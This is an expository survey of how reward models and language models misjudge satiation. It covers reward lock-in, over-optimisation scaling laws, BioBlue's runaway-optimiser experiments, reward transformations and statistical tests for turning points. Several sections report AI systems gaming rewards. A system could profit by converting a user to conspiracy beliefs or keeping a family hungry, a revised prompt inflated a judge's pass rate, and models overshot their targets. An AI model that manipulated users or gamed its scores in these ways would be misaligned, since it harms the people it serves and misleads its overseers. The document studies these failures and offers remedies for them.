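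Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. People who weren't patients guessed 0.39. Different use of the scale doesn't seem to explain the gap, since another study found that making the scale more precise widened it. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that healthy people underestimate how well patients adapt. A follower of Sen could accept these numbers and reply that patients have lowered their expectations. How patients feel doesn't settle which description is right, since the dispute is over how much their feelings should count.

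### Ratings as a record of the rater's state

A reward model that ignores the rater's state turns these changing tastes into fixed scores. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem by attaching a label, θ, to each reward. The label stands for everything about a person's state of mind that affects their judgement, including moods and beliefs as well as preferences. On one interpretation of standard reward modelling, developers learn the reward that people apply at the start, in state θ₀, and train the system to maximise

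$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here s_t is the situation at time t, which includes everything except the person's state of mind, and a_t is what the system does. The situation changes from one step to the next but θ₀ stays fixed, so the system still scores its actions as the rater would have on the day of the rating.

Suppose an extra weekly serving of meat is worth 10 points to a family while it is hungry and 2 once it is well fed, and buying it means giving up other things worth 4 points. The family rates the assistant while hungry, and two weeks later its income recovers. Under the fixed reward, the serving still yields a net gain of 6 points every week, or 60 over ten weeks, so the assistant keeps adding it. The family actually gains 6 points in each of the first two weeks and loses 2 in each of the other eight, which leaves it 4 points worse off than with no extra meat.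 If the assistant had stopped after the second week, the family would have been 12 points better off than with no extra meat.

Carroll and colleagues call the general danger "reward lock-in". Their example is a therapy chatbot fitted to the preferences of a user named Charlie, who at first approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

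Scoring each action by the person's state at the time would stop the assistant from serving unwanted meat, but it creates another problem. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first, so the system loses 100 points, but he becomes a believer who values each further theory at 100 points. Over more than two steps, the system scores highest by converting him. The meal-planning assistant could face a similar incentive, though the paper doesn't discuss hunger. It gains 6 points for an extra serving if the family is hungry and little or nothing if they are full. If the ratings cover only the meals and not the misery between them, the assistant would score best by keeping the family hungry.

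Recording how hungry each rater was would let a model learn separate scores for hungry and full people, if it had data from both. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding the person's state to the model still doesn't determine which judgement should count when a person's judgements differ between states. For a plate of food, the natural choice is the judgement of the person who will eat it, in the state they will be in when they eat. It is harder to choose between the judgements of the women in Andhra Pradesh before and after the programme, or between those of Bob's two selves. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many settings.

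## Experiments with reward models and language models

A direct test of the meal planner's problem would fit a reward model to the choices of people who are short of a good, then check its scores against the choices of people who have plenty. Researchers would have to record what each rater had and lacked, but Smart and colleagues found that most papers on value alignment don't even specify whose values they mean. Experiments on how reward models fail and how language models handle limits are only indirect evidence, because they did not compare raters who had too little with raters who had enough. They do show what happens when a system optimises a flawed score, and whether a language model keeps to a limit when its rewards make the limit clear.

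### When a rising score stops helping

A reward model's errors are hard to measure because nobody has a perfect record of what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore used a fixed reward model, called the gold model, in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained other reward models, called proxies, on those labels. When they optimised answers against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell, an effect known as over-optimisation.

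Researchers measure how far optimisation has gone by K, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained system's answers and those of the model it started as. K is zero if the system answers exactly as before, and it grows as the system favours answers that the starting model would rarely have given. A simple way to optimise is to generate N answers and return the one with the highest score. K is then at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for the best of ten answers and 5.9 for the best of a thousand. In the 2022 experiments, the gold score first rose in proportion to √K, so doubling the gain took four times the divergence.

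*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in systems trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also cites partial remedies, such as fitting several reward models and optimising a cautious combination of their scores. This helps only where the models disagree. If every model learned from families who eat one or two servings of meat a week, they might all give sixteen servings a high score, and combining their scores would not reveal the mistake.

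### What a hundred times more comparisons would add

The 2022 study varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model of the problem. Each possible answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of the answers relevant. The starting model chooses among the relevant answers without regard to their rewards, so it earns μ on average. If the trained system has seen M comparisons and has moved at most K from the starting model, its average gain over μ, written Δ, satisfies

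$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two terms inside the minimum are separate limits. The first applies even to a system that knows every reward, because moving a distance K from the starting model can raise the expected reward by at most σ√(2K). For the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 answers, this limit is 1.7σ, 2.7σ and 3.4σ. Always picking the truly best answer would gain about 1.5σ, 2.5σ and 3.2σ, so the limit is fairly tight.

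The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the system can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. If M is 10,000 and p is 0.01, the average gain cannot exceed 3.3σ, however hard the system optimises. Aouad and colleagues also prove that comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers achieves at least 1/√2 of the bound when the numbers are large. Both results hold whether the labels are always right or have the noise that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes.

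Growth of this kind is very slow. Suppose K is not the constraint and the gain grows as √log M. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 multiplies it by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 1{,}000{,}000}{\log 10{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{13.8}{9.2}} \approx 1.22$$

A hundred times as much data therefore raises the attainable gain by about 22 per cent. The full bound gives an increase of 21 per cent if p is 1 and 37 per cent if p is 0.01.

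To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and fitted proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to its labels. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generated 600 answers to each, and paired these to make 300,000 comparisons. They fitted each proxy to different amounts of this data, starting from 600 comparisons. For each amount, they used the proxy to select the best of N answers to new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any N.

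For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in that peak (R² = 0.992), compared with 80 per cent for a line in √M and 57 per cent for a line in M. Across all three proxies, the R² for √log M was between 0.97 and 0.99 with clean labels. For the two smaller proxies, it was about 0.95 to 0.96 when random noise had reversed a third of the labels.

The results are less clear about the exact form of this growth. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fits almost as well as one in √log M when the labels are clean (0.990) and slightly better when they are noisy. If the gain grew with log M, the hundredfold increase in comparisons would raise it by 50 per cent. √log M fits the larger proxies better when the labels are clean. The fitted lines also have a constant term, which changes the percentages, and a million comparisons is more than three times the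 largest number tested. With either form, the gain grows far more slowly than the number of comparisons.

By this rule, surveying a hundred times as many poor families would make the meal planner somewhat better at finding menus that poor families like. It would do nothing about the difference between those families and the planner's customers, because the theory and the experiments both use one fixed set of true rewards. In the experiments, the same 70-billion-parameter model judged the training answers and the test answers. An experiment that used a different model to judge the test answers would be closer to the move from deprivation to abundance.

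The theory also leaves out extrapolation. It treats each answer's reward as independent of the others, so comparisons provide no information about an answer that was not in the data, and the ideal score for that answer is the average, μ. Optimising the ideal score can never lower the true reward. The gain stops growing once the data provide no more information, but it does not fall. A neural network reward model lacks this safeguard because it may score menus outside its data by continuing the trend.

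Aouad and colleagues suggest setting K at about log(pM), so that the system uses only what the data can support. In their experiments, they could also use the gold model to find the best stopping point. The meal planner's developers have no gold model for well-fed households, and a K suited to poor families' menus could be too large for anyone else.

### When the true reward does not fall

Optimising a proxy reward more strongly does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simple example in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. The proxy still ranks answers correctly, even though every score is wrong, so choosing the best of more answers never lowers the expected true reward. The paper also summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which distinguishes four patterns as optimisation increases: the true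 reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover.

The example of Ada's meat shows how one faulty score can produce the first three. Every rising curve fitted to her choices ranks menus by servings of meat, so an assistant that generates N menus and returns the highest-scoring one always returns the one with the most meat. Her true value, 10x − x² for x servings, peaks at five. The table gives her average value when the starting model draws menus uniformly from each of three ranges.

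| Menus generated (N) | 0 to 5 servings | 0 to 8 servings | 5 to 10 servings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 18.7 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 21.6 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 24.6 | 19.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 16.5 | 0.5 |

Every column uses the same score, and only the number of servings the starting model tends to propose differs. If the model never proposes more than five servings, optimising a score that always favours more is harmless. For results to fall and then recover, the score would need a different kind of error, overrating middling options but rating the very best ones correctly.

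Ben always wants more meat, so the same score ranks his menus correctly and optimising it never hurts him. A developer who tested the assistant on people like Ben would find no over-optimisation at any N. They would also find none if they tested it on Ada with a starting model that rarely suggests large amounts. An experiment that shows no decline is therefore weak evidence that the score has the right turning point.

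The score can also rise while the true reward stays flat. Wahi describes an automated prompt revision that raised a judge's pass rate for a system's explanations, one measure of quality, from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The revised prompt had merely adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

### Language models and limits they can see

In *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026), language models often went past a limit even though they received information about it at every step. The study ran two models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, through four text-only simulations. At each step, the model replied with a number or a pair of numbers, such as how many potatoes to eat, and then received its rewards and the new state of the simulation. Each run lasted 100 steps, and each model did every task ten times.

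The first task was to harvest a food supply that regrew faster when more of it was left standing. The second was to keep one bodily level near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. The third had two such levels with separate targets. In the fourth, the model divided ten units per step between two goals, each of which yielded less for every additional unit.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
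|---|---|---|
| Renewable food supply | Harvested too little | Harvested too much |
| One level with a target | Mostly succeeded | Mostly succeeded |
| Two levels with targets | Often pushed one far past its target | Often pushed one far past its target |
| Two goals with diminishing returns | Tended to pursue one and neglect the other | Tended to pursue one and neglect the other |

The failures on the first task were mild. In one run, GPT-4o mini ended up repeating harvests of two, three and four units while the supply was at its maximum of 20. By the simulation's regrowth formula, it could have taken five units every time without reducing the supply.

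Some failures were extreme when the models had two targets. The reward function added 1 point for each unit consumed and subtracted 10 points for each unit by which a level was off target, once the gap exceeded 10. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for the first few steps, then consumed more and more of the second resource. Near the end, it was consuming 325 units in a step, and the level was almost 11,000 above its target of 100. The model gained 325 points for consumption in that step and lost more than 100,000 for the excess. It could have lowered the level by consuming nothing and waiting, as both models did when they had only one target.

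The task with diminishing returns produced a similar result. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku first divided its ten units each step fairly evenly between the two goals, but from the eleventh step onwards it gave all ten to the first. By step 100, the totals were 1,076 and 154. Under the task's logarithmic reward, the last ten units earned 0.9 points on the first goal but would have earned 6.3 on the second. By then, a separate penalty for imbalance was deducting 460 points a step. Excluding penalties, an even split would have earned about a third more over the whole run.

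Performance improved when Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a hint to the instructions that balancing the totals was beneficial, though some runs still failed. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, call the improvement significant but add that models which start to run away usually do not recover. An early summary in the project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly succeeded with the hint and failed without it. The original instructions had already said that returns diminish, but the model apparently failed to conclude that it should balance the totals.

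Pihlakas and Kuriakose read the logs by hand and report patterns instead of totals or failure rates, because runs go wrong at different steps and on different goals, and averaging would hide this. With ten runs per task, any rate would also be imprecise. Both models were small ones from 2024, and far more capable models have replaced them, so the results may not hold for current systems. The instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" may have encouraged the models to maximise, although restraint earned the best rewards in these tasks.

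The cause is unclear too. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, so that one large number leads to another. They also suggest that training on simple sums of several rewards may favour maximising one of them. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* puts more weight on the copying explanation, but leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only when there are several goals. None of the paper's reported experiments trained a model on rewards that level off or start to fall to see whether it then does better on these tasks.

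For the meal planner, this is a separate risk from a faulty reward model. Even if the developers learned that a household wants five servings a week, an assistant that plans meals for months while also watching the budget could drift from that limit. Testing a single week's menu would not reveal the drift, since most of the failures in BioBlue came after a period of sensible behaviour.

### Flattening the score

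One response to over-optimisation is to change the score before the system optimises it, so that further gains count for less once the score is good enough. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a method from economics. The Inada conditions are assumptions about a utility function, including that an extra unit is worth a great deal to someone who has almost nothing and almost nothing to someone who has a great deal. Their Inada transformation replaces each raw score r with

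$$\text{IRT}(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & r > \tau \\[2mm] \beta\,(r-\tau) & r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

with ln(r − τ + 1) in the upper line when γ is 1. The threshold, τ, marks a satisfactory score. Below it, the penalty factor β makes each lost point count for more. Above it, the formula is the constant-elasticity utility function with γ in place of η, so a higher γ flattens the curve faster.

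The experiment used Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and two reward models, one scoring how helpful an answer is and the other how harmless. The usual practice is to add the two scores, so a very helpful but dangerous answer can get the same total as a fairly helpful and safe one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness score, then trained one system on the new total and another on the plain sum. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, judged the answers. Leaving out ties, the system trained on the new total won 75 per cent of comparisons for harmlessness and 52 per cent for helpfulness. Counting ties as half a win, the figure for harmlessness is 61 per cent, which implies that more than half of those comparisons were ties.

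Most of the benefit seems to have come from the formula's extra penalty for low scores, which represent having too little. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed this penalty, helpfulness dropped severely because the system dodged many questions. Removing the flattening above the threshold made the answers slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence for flattening, the part of the formula that matters for people who have plenty.

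The slope above the threshold is 1/(r − τ + 1)^γ, which is always positive, so a rising score still rises after the transformation. When there is only one score, the same option therefore still scores highest. For example, with the settings that worked best in the experiment (β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0), the straight line fitted to Ada's choices, 7x + 1.5, becomes ln(7x + 2.5). An assistant that maximises this will still give her ten free servings.

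Flattening does make the error easier to restrain. Under the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, with a strength of 1, the untransformed line multiplies the odds of ten servings against three by about 10²¹, while the transformed line only triples them. A penalty on each serving would also have more effect. At 0.2 per serving on the new scale, the assistant would stop at 4.6 servings, and at 0.1 it would stop at 9.6. Neither number reflects how much meat Ada wants, and Ben would get the same amounts.

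The threshold has a weak basis as well. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried a small set of values for the three parameters and kept the combination that won most often on held-out prompts. Zero may have been a good threshold for those reward models and that judge, but the zero of a Bradley-Terry scale is arbitrary. Adding ten points to every raw score would put almost every answer above the threshold. A threshold chosen this way also reflects the judge's preferences, so if the judge had learned from deprived people, their deprivation would affect what counts as "enough".

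*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a different transformation reduced reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task better. Adding the transformed scores for helpfulness and harmlessness also favoured answers that were good on both over answers that were outstanding on one. That could help a meal planner weigh meat against vegetables and cost. Like the Inada transformation, this transformation works on scores that a reward model has already produced, so it cannot restore information about excess that the comparisons lacked.

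### Giving the reward a set point

A homeostatic reward turns down as well as flattening. It is highest when some level is at or near a target, called the set point, and lower on either side, as with body temperature. BioBlue's tasks with targets use such a reward. If H is the current level and H\* the set point, the penalty is

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 0 & |H - H^*| \le 10 \\ 10\,|H - H^*| & |H - H^*| > 10 \end{cases}$$

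The range of 10 on either side keeps the system from reacting to every small change. This reward depends on the person's level after eating, and not only on how much food the assistant supplies, which addresses one of the meal planner's two problems. Suppose the set point is 100 and a portion raises the level by 10. The portion removes a penalty of 200 points for a hungry person at 80 and adds a penalty of 200 for a full person at 110. Because the reward already accounts for the person's state, the developers don't need to fit separate scores for hungry and full people.

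A reward with a set point requires someone to measure the level and choose the set point. In BioBlue, Pihlakas and Kuriakose supplied both, which was reasonable because they were testing whether models respect a target. For a real household, somebody would have to decide what the target represents. In the family whose choices peaked at fourteen servings a week, enjoyment peaked at seven and health at four. Each of those numbers is a defensible set point, but the choices of families with one or two servings a week don't provide evidence for any of them.

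A rough set point may still be better than none. Ada loses (s − 5)² points when she gets s servings instead of five, so she loses 4 points with a set point of three or seven, and 25 with the rising score, which gives her ten servings. Any set point between zero and ten would be better for her than the rising score. However, Ben loses 20 points if the same protection limits him to five servings.

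## Data and statistical tests that can find a turning point

To give Ada five servings and Ben as many as he likes, the developers have to observe how each values larger amounts. The range of amounts they observe matters far more than the number of observations.

### Why range matters more than quantity

Suppose the developers don't know that Ada's value for x servings is u(x) = 10x − x², but do assume a curve of the form k + bx − cx². They collect n ratings from people like her, spread evenly over amounts from 0 to a, and each rating has a random error with standard deviation σ. The standard error of the estimated curvature, c, is then

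$$\text{SE}(\hat{c}) = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{180}}{a^2\sqrt{n}}$$

Doubling the range of amounts divides the standard error of the estimate of c by four. Getting the same improvement from more ratings over the old range would take sixteen times as many ratings. If the true value of c is 1, σ is 5 and n is 100, the standard error is 0.75 for amounts from 0 to 3 and 0.19 for amounts from 0 to 6.

An error in the estimated curvature, c, has a large effect on the estimated peak. Ratings of 0 to 3 servings fix the slope at 1.5 servings fairly well, at 7 points a serving. Holding that slope constant, the estimated peak is at 1.5 + 7/(2c) servings. This gives 5 servings if c is estimated at its true value of 1, but 8.5 if it is estimated at half that, which is an error of less than one standard error. The 95 per cent confidence interval for c includes zero, which would mean there is no peak. With ratings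 of 0 to 6 servings, the interval for the peak runs from about 4.4 to 6.2 servings.

All of this assumes that the curve really is quadratic, which Ben's is not.

### Testing the slope at both ends

A statistically significant squared term in a quadratic regression shows only that the fitted curve bends, and a curve can flatten without falling. Researchers often report a turning point on this evidence. Some also check that the estimated peak lies within the range of the data, but the peak may be so close to the edge that the decline beyond it could be chance.

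In *With or Without U?*, Lind and Mehlum (2007) test the slope at each end of the data. Their test finds a hump only if the curve is rising significantly at the lowest amount and falling significantly at the highest. If each slope is tested at the 5 per cent level, this is equivalent to requiring the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the peak to lie inside the range of the data.

Their example is the Kuznets curve, the hypothesis that inequality first rises and then falls as countries get richer. In 232 observations from 29 countries, the squared term was clearly significant (t = 2.89), but the evidence for a downward slope at the highest income was weaker (t = 1.85, p = 0.03). The 90 per cent interval for the peak was also wide, and the income at its upper end was more than eight times that at its lower end.

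The table applies the test to 100 ratings from people like Ada, with σ still at 5.

| Range of servings | Standard error of c | True slope at the top | Standard error of that slope | Chance of detecting the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.75 | +4 | 2.3 | under 0.1% |
| 0 to 5 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.4 | 5% |
| 0 to 6 | 0.19 | −2 | 1.2 | 53% |
| 0 to 8 | 0.10 | −6 | 0.9 | over 99% |

More ratings between 0 and 3 would make detection even less likely, because they would show more clearly that Ada's value is still rising at three servings.

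The main objection to the test is that it still relies on a quadratic. In *Two-lines*, Simonsohn (2017) reports that quadratic tests, including this one, can have a false-positive rate of 100 per cent under realistic conditions, for example when the true curve is a logarithm. The quadratic that best fits ln(1 + x) over 0 to 30 servings peaks at about 26 and then falls. With enough data, its downward slope at 30 would be significant, even though the logarithm never stops rising. Under other conditions, a quadratic test misses a real turning point even with unlimited data.

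Kostyshak (2017) explains in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships* that a fitted quadratic is most accurate where most of the data are and can be badly wrong where data are sparse. Simonsohn's *Bending Over Backwards* (2025) shows this in a study of 188 workers, which had concluded that moderate AI use makes people most creative. On a scale from 1 to 7, 38 per cent of the workers reported AI use below 2, and fewer than 10 per cent reported 6 or more. When Simonsohn removed the workers below 2 but kept all the heavy users, the downturn at high use disappeared. It had come from fitting a quadratic to data in which creativity rose steeply at low use.

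A survey of many poor families and a few rich ones has the same imbalance. The first servings of meat do poor families a lot of good, so a quadratic fitted to everyone could put a turning point among the rich families even if those families showed no decline. Data mostly from poor families can also hide a real turning point.

### Two lines and kinks

Simonsohn's alternative fits one straight line to the low amounts and another to the high ones. The result counts as evidence of a hump only if the first slope is significantly positive and the second significantly negative. A straight line estimates the average slope over its range even when the true relation is curved, so the test doesn't require the right formula for the curve. An algorithm places the break between the lines to strengthen the weaker result at the expense of the stronger one. In the creativity study, this test found no significant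 hump (p = 0.81).

A reader, Yair Heller, found that the original test had a false-positive rate of about 20 per cent in a case where the data were noisier on the flat part of the curve than elsewhere. Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that allow the noise to vary. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had passed on Heller's message, wrote in *Post-publication review succeeds again!* (2017) that he did not accept the hypothesis-testing framework that Heller and Simonsohn were using.

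Dropping the quadratic assumption makes the peak harder to detect. If the ratings cover 0 to 6 servings, only those above five servings show any decline, and the two-lines test would need roughly 6,000 ratings for an even chance of detecting Ada's peak. If they cover 0 to 8 servings and the break between the lines is at five, 100 ratings would give the test about a 90 per cent chance. If they cover only 0 to 3 servings, both lines slope upwards wherever the break is.

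Kostyshak proposes a test that measures how much a curve fitted to the data must be smoothed before it has no more than one turn. If it needs a lot of smoothing, the true curve probably has more than one turn. But a curve that always rises also passes the test, so passing is not evidence of a turning point.

Another method looks for a kink, an amount at which the slope changes abruptly. Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, fits two lines that meet at each candidate amount and keeps the amount with the smallest squared error. To judge whether the kink is real, Hansen simulates data without one and measures how much a kink improves the fit by chance. In simulations, a test set to give false positives 10 per cent of the time gave them 10.6 per cent of the time. It detected a change in slope of 0.08 in 54 per cent of samples and a change of 0.16 in 98 per cent.

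Locating the kink was harder. Ordinary 90 per cent confidence intervals contained the true kink as little as 67 per cent of the time, compared with 87 to 91 per cent for the intervals Hansen recommends. Hansen applied the method to 218 years of American data to look for a level of government debt above which economic growth slows. The best estimate was 44 per cent of national income, with an interval from 31 to 70 per cent, but the test could not rule out a straight line (p = 0.15). Hansen did not look for a kink at debt levels above 70 per cent, the upper end of the interval.

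The method needs observations on both sides of a kink, so it can search only within the range of the data. It can't find a kink at five servings of meat a week using data from families who eat one or two. The developers must also check that the slope above the kink is negative, because a kink isn't always a turning point. If Ada's slope fell from 7 to 4, for example, she would still want more.

Hansen requires the fitted lines to meet, while Simonsohn argues that they need not. Arslan's objection to unjoined lines in the income data is sound if the lines are meant to describe the curve. But if they are meant to test the direction of the slope on each side, joining them lets data from one side influence the slope on the other, which Simonsohn shows can produce many false positives.

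A bend that passes any of these tests may still come from faulty measurement, as in the salt studies.

### Ways to collect better data

Adding a few people who already have plenty is often the most efficient way to improve the estimate of curvature. If 90 of the 100 ratings cover 0 to 3 servings and the other ten come from households that eat eight, the standard error of the curvature falls from 0.75 to 0.10. Getting the same precision from poor families alone would take about 5,300 ratings. The ten ratings should cover several large amounts, because ratings at only one can't show whether a quadratic is the right shape.

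Rich and poor households may differ in other ways, which could bias the estimate. If the ten rich households rate every week 10 points higher for reasons unrelated to meat, the estimated peak moves from 5 servings to 6.1. Asking each household to compare two menus would remove this error, because the extra 10 points apply to both menus. It would not help if rich households like meat less than poor households do.

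Offering food free shows how much the poor families themselves would take. If a serving costs £2, offering 100 families up to twelve servings a week for eight weeks costs at most £19,200. Serving the meals on site would stop families from selling or storing the surplus. Results from the first weeks may be misleading because families, like Balleine's rats, may need time to learn what the food is worth to them when they aren't hungry. Even after that, the method measures what families choose, which may be more than is good for them.

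Asking people how much would be too much costs almost nothing, but hungry people tend to answer too high. Developers could estimate a correction by feeding a small group first. In the earlier example of projection bias, the hungry person's answer of 3.5 portions was halfway between the true peaks of five when hungry and two when full, which gives an α of 0.5. The developers could use that figure to correct the answers of people they had not fed. This calculation works only if the value function has the same curvature in both states, and it would undercorrect the answers of people who have never been full and so can't imagine it as well.

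Randomised trials are the best way to find out what is good for people. Researchers measure how much each participant already gets, then assign doses at random among people with similar levels. Such trials are expensive, and even one as large as SELECT had too few men with low selenium to test whether supplements helped them. To detect a difference in effect between two halves of a sample, researchers need four times as many participants as to detect an average effect of the same size. Testing several doses makes the turning point easier to locate, but researchers can't ethically assign amounts they expect to be harmful, so trials tend to have little data past that point. Volunteers may also differ from the people the system will serve.

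Following the same people as they grow richer avoids comparing different people, but it can take years. Some participants drop out, and those who escape poverty first may not be typical. Giving money to people chosen at random is quicker, and those who become richer don't differ systematically from those who don't, but the gifts in Dwyer and Dunn's study cost two million dollars.

The developers can run any of these designs with less data by asking questions for which plausible models make different predictions. To tell the rising curve in the opening example from the one that turns down, they would need well over 2,000 choices between one serving and two, but three choices between eight servings and sixteen would usually be enough.

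This approach depends on having models whose predictions differ at the amounts where a turning point might lie. If every model the developers consider predicts that reward keeps rising in much the same way, they will see little reason to ask people about large amounts. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than most earlier work had recognised. Larger models tended to be overconfident.

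### Acting without the data

When the developers have no data on large amounts, the assistant can work with bounds instead of a single prediction. Suppose they know Ada's values up to three servings, where the slope is 4 points per serving, and assume that each further serving adds no more than the one before and that none takes away more than 10 points. If the assistant supplies x servings out of a possible ten, it could miss up to 4(10 − x) points by stopping too soon or lose up to 10(x − 3) points by going too far. Supplying five servings minimizes the larger of these two possible losses, since both are then 20 points.

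Five is Ada's best amount only by coincidence. Ben would lose exactly 20 points. If the developers had assumed that a serving could take away up to 24 points, the same rule would give four servings. An assistant that considered only the worst possible result would stay at three. The bounds make the assumption about harm explicit, but someone still has to supply it.

Reward models can also be made pessimistic, so that uncertain options score lower. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general formula. If r is the uncertain score and E is the average over its possible values, the pessimistic score is

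$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log E\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

This is close to the average score when β is large and to the lowest score when β is small. If the possible scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β).

The three models fitted to Ada's first three servings show how pessimism can fail. Their scores are all still rising at ten servings. The pessimistic score increases whenever all three scores do, whatever β is, so the assistant would still supply ten servings.

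The version for normal distributions behaves differently because the models disagree more as the number of servings grows. Without the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, the assistant would stop at about 3.8 servings if β is 1, 6.6 if β is 5 and 9.1 if β is 10. Hahami and colleagues recommend this version when there are only a few models, but note that its score can fall below the lowest score from any of them. With β at 1, it gives ten servings a score of −107. The assistant stops for a reason unrelated to what Ada wants, and it would stop Ben at the same point. Adding a fourth model that turns down, such as the quadratic, would make the worst-case score peak at five servings, so pessimism is useful only if the developers have already allowed for the possibility that more servings can be too many.

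Pessimistic reward models have had some success on ordinary tasks. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to fit people's comparisons while giving low scores to the answers that optimisation would otherwise select. Summaries chosen from a set of candidates using this model beat human-written ones 39.2 per cent of the time, compared with 32.0 per cent using the original reward model. The theoretical guarantee compares the system only with policies that the data cover, so it doesn't ensure good menus for households unlike those in the data.

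Measuring uncertainty has a similar limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tests its uncertainty estimates on comparisons held back from the training data, and warns that the estimates may become unreliable if conditions change severely. A meal planner trained on poor families and tested on other poor families could look well calibrated and still be overconfident about rich ones.

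The assistant can also get help with uncertain judgements. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), Xu, Lu and colleagues use a quick reward model for most comparisons and send the uncertain ones to a slower language model that reasons before answering. The reward model was more uncertain on data unlike its training data, and its uncertain judgements were more often wrong. On a hard set of comparisons, a leading reward model was right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9 per cent.

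A stronger model may accurately predict how much meat is healthy, but only the household can report how much meat it enjoys. The assistant could add one serving at a time and ask after the meals, so that nobody has to imagine being full. It would not need to find the exact peak, because Ada loses only 1 point if she gets one serving too many or too few. If the ratings had an error of 5 points, distinguishing five servings from six would take hundreds of weeks, but distinguishing five from ten would usually take only a few weeks. The household's answers would not reveal harm that takes years to appear, so the assistant would also need a limit from health research.
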